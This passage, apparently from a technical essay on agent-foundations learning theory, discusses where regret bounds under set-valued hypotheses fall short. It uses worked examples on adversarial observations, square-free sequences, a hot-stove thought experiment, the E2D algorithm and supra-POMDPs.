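Replacing the distributions with sets does not solve this by itself. If a hypothesis limits the probability of observation 1 to 0.99, the pattern still eventually breaks, since 1,000 repetitions have a probability of at most about 0.00004. If a hypothesis lets the adversary choose every observation, the agent loses an average of 6 per round when the adversary alternates, but at least 10 per round when it always chooses observation 1. The worst case doesn't involve the pattern, so the policy's flaw doesn't increase its worst-case loss.

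However, sets make it easier to add a hypothesis that exposes the flaw. Suppose the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered observation is 0 and the rest are arbitrary. Under this hypothesis, an agent that always plays X loses at most 5 per round. The flawed policy can lose 6 per round, so its regret is 1 per round.

A hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. Suppose observation 1 occurs exactly at the square-free positions, those not divisible by the square of any prime. No POMDP with finitely many states produces this sequence, but a model with 36 states can express the rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 has observation 0. Under this rule, an agent that plays X loses at most 6.67 per round, whatever the adversary does. An agent that always played Y on the square-free sequence would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per round, so a learner with low regret for this rule can't do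 that.

How much this kind of regret bound guarantees depends on whether the agent's hypotheses account for most of the good outcomes in the environment. If outcomes are much better than any true hypothesis implies, the agent can waste the surplus without incurring regret. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand, but unexpectedly good weather more than makes up for the pain. The regret bound then no longer rules out touching the stove.

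The definition of E2D allows the same behaviour. If the predicted reward of every action exceeds what every remaining hypothesis guarantees, all shortfalls are negative. The opponent's best choice is then to give every hypothesis zero weight, so the coefficient is 0 for any action probabilities. The algorithm may therefore choose an action that is worse than another after every possible observation, even though the reward function is known. The agent can avoid this case by picking, among the values of p that attain the minimum, the one with the highest predicted reward. The theorem's upper bound still applies because it holds for every such p.

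Such behaviour would be harder to rule out with a hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything else in the environment. A limit for every 100 rounds fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole discounted lifetime would have to depend on the discount factor γ, which can make learning impossible. For example, a hypothesis might be that the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns everything to gold. To test this, the agent would have to burn itself for half of its effective lifetime of 1/(1 − γ) steps, however close γ is to 1. With γ = 0.99, that is 50 burns in 100 steps.

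Defenders of the theory reply that any learner must sometimes try actions that seem harmful, just as early chemists ran experiments that may have looked foolish. A natural algorithm, such as one that follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, would touch the stove only if doing so were worthwhile under a plausible hypothesis. This is a reasonable defence of such algorithms, but the regret bound alone does not imply that an agent will behave this way.

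A stronger requirement would be that the agent's policy remains optimal when the environment contains a little random noise. Suppose a good observation has loss 0 and a bad one has loss 1, and action b adds 0.1 more loss than action a. If the environment can produce any observation, the worst case is a bad observation in every round. A policy that plays b only after good observations is then as good as always playing a, because good observations never occur. With some noise they do occur, so always playing a is the only optimal policy.

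However, several hypotheses can be true at once, which conflicts with this requirement. Under a narrower hypothesis in which b leads to good observations, playing b may be the right policy, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both hypotheses. One could restrict the hypotheses to environments that don't depend on the agent's actions, but then the agent may need to randomise in ways that the adversary can't foresee. That would remove at least part of the theory's ability to represent Newcombian problems, since the supra-POMDP relies on an adversary that can anticipate what the agent will do.
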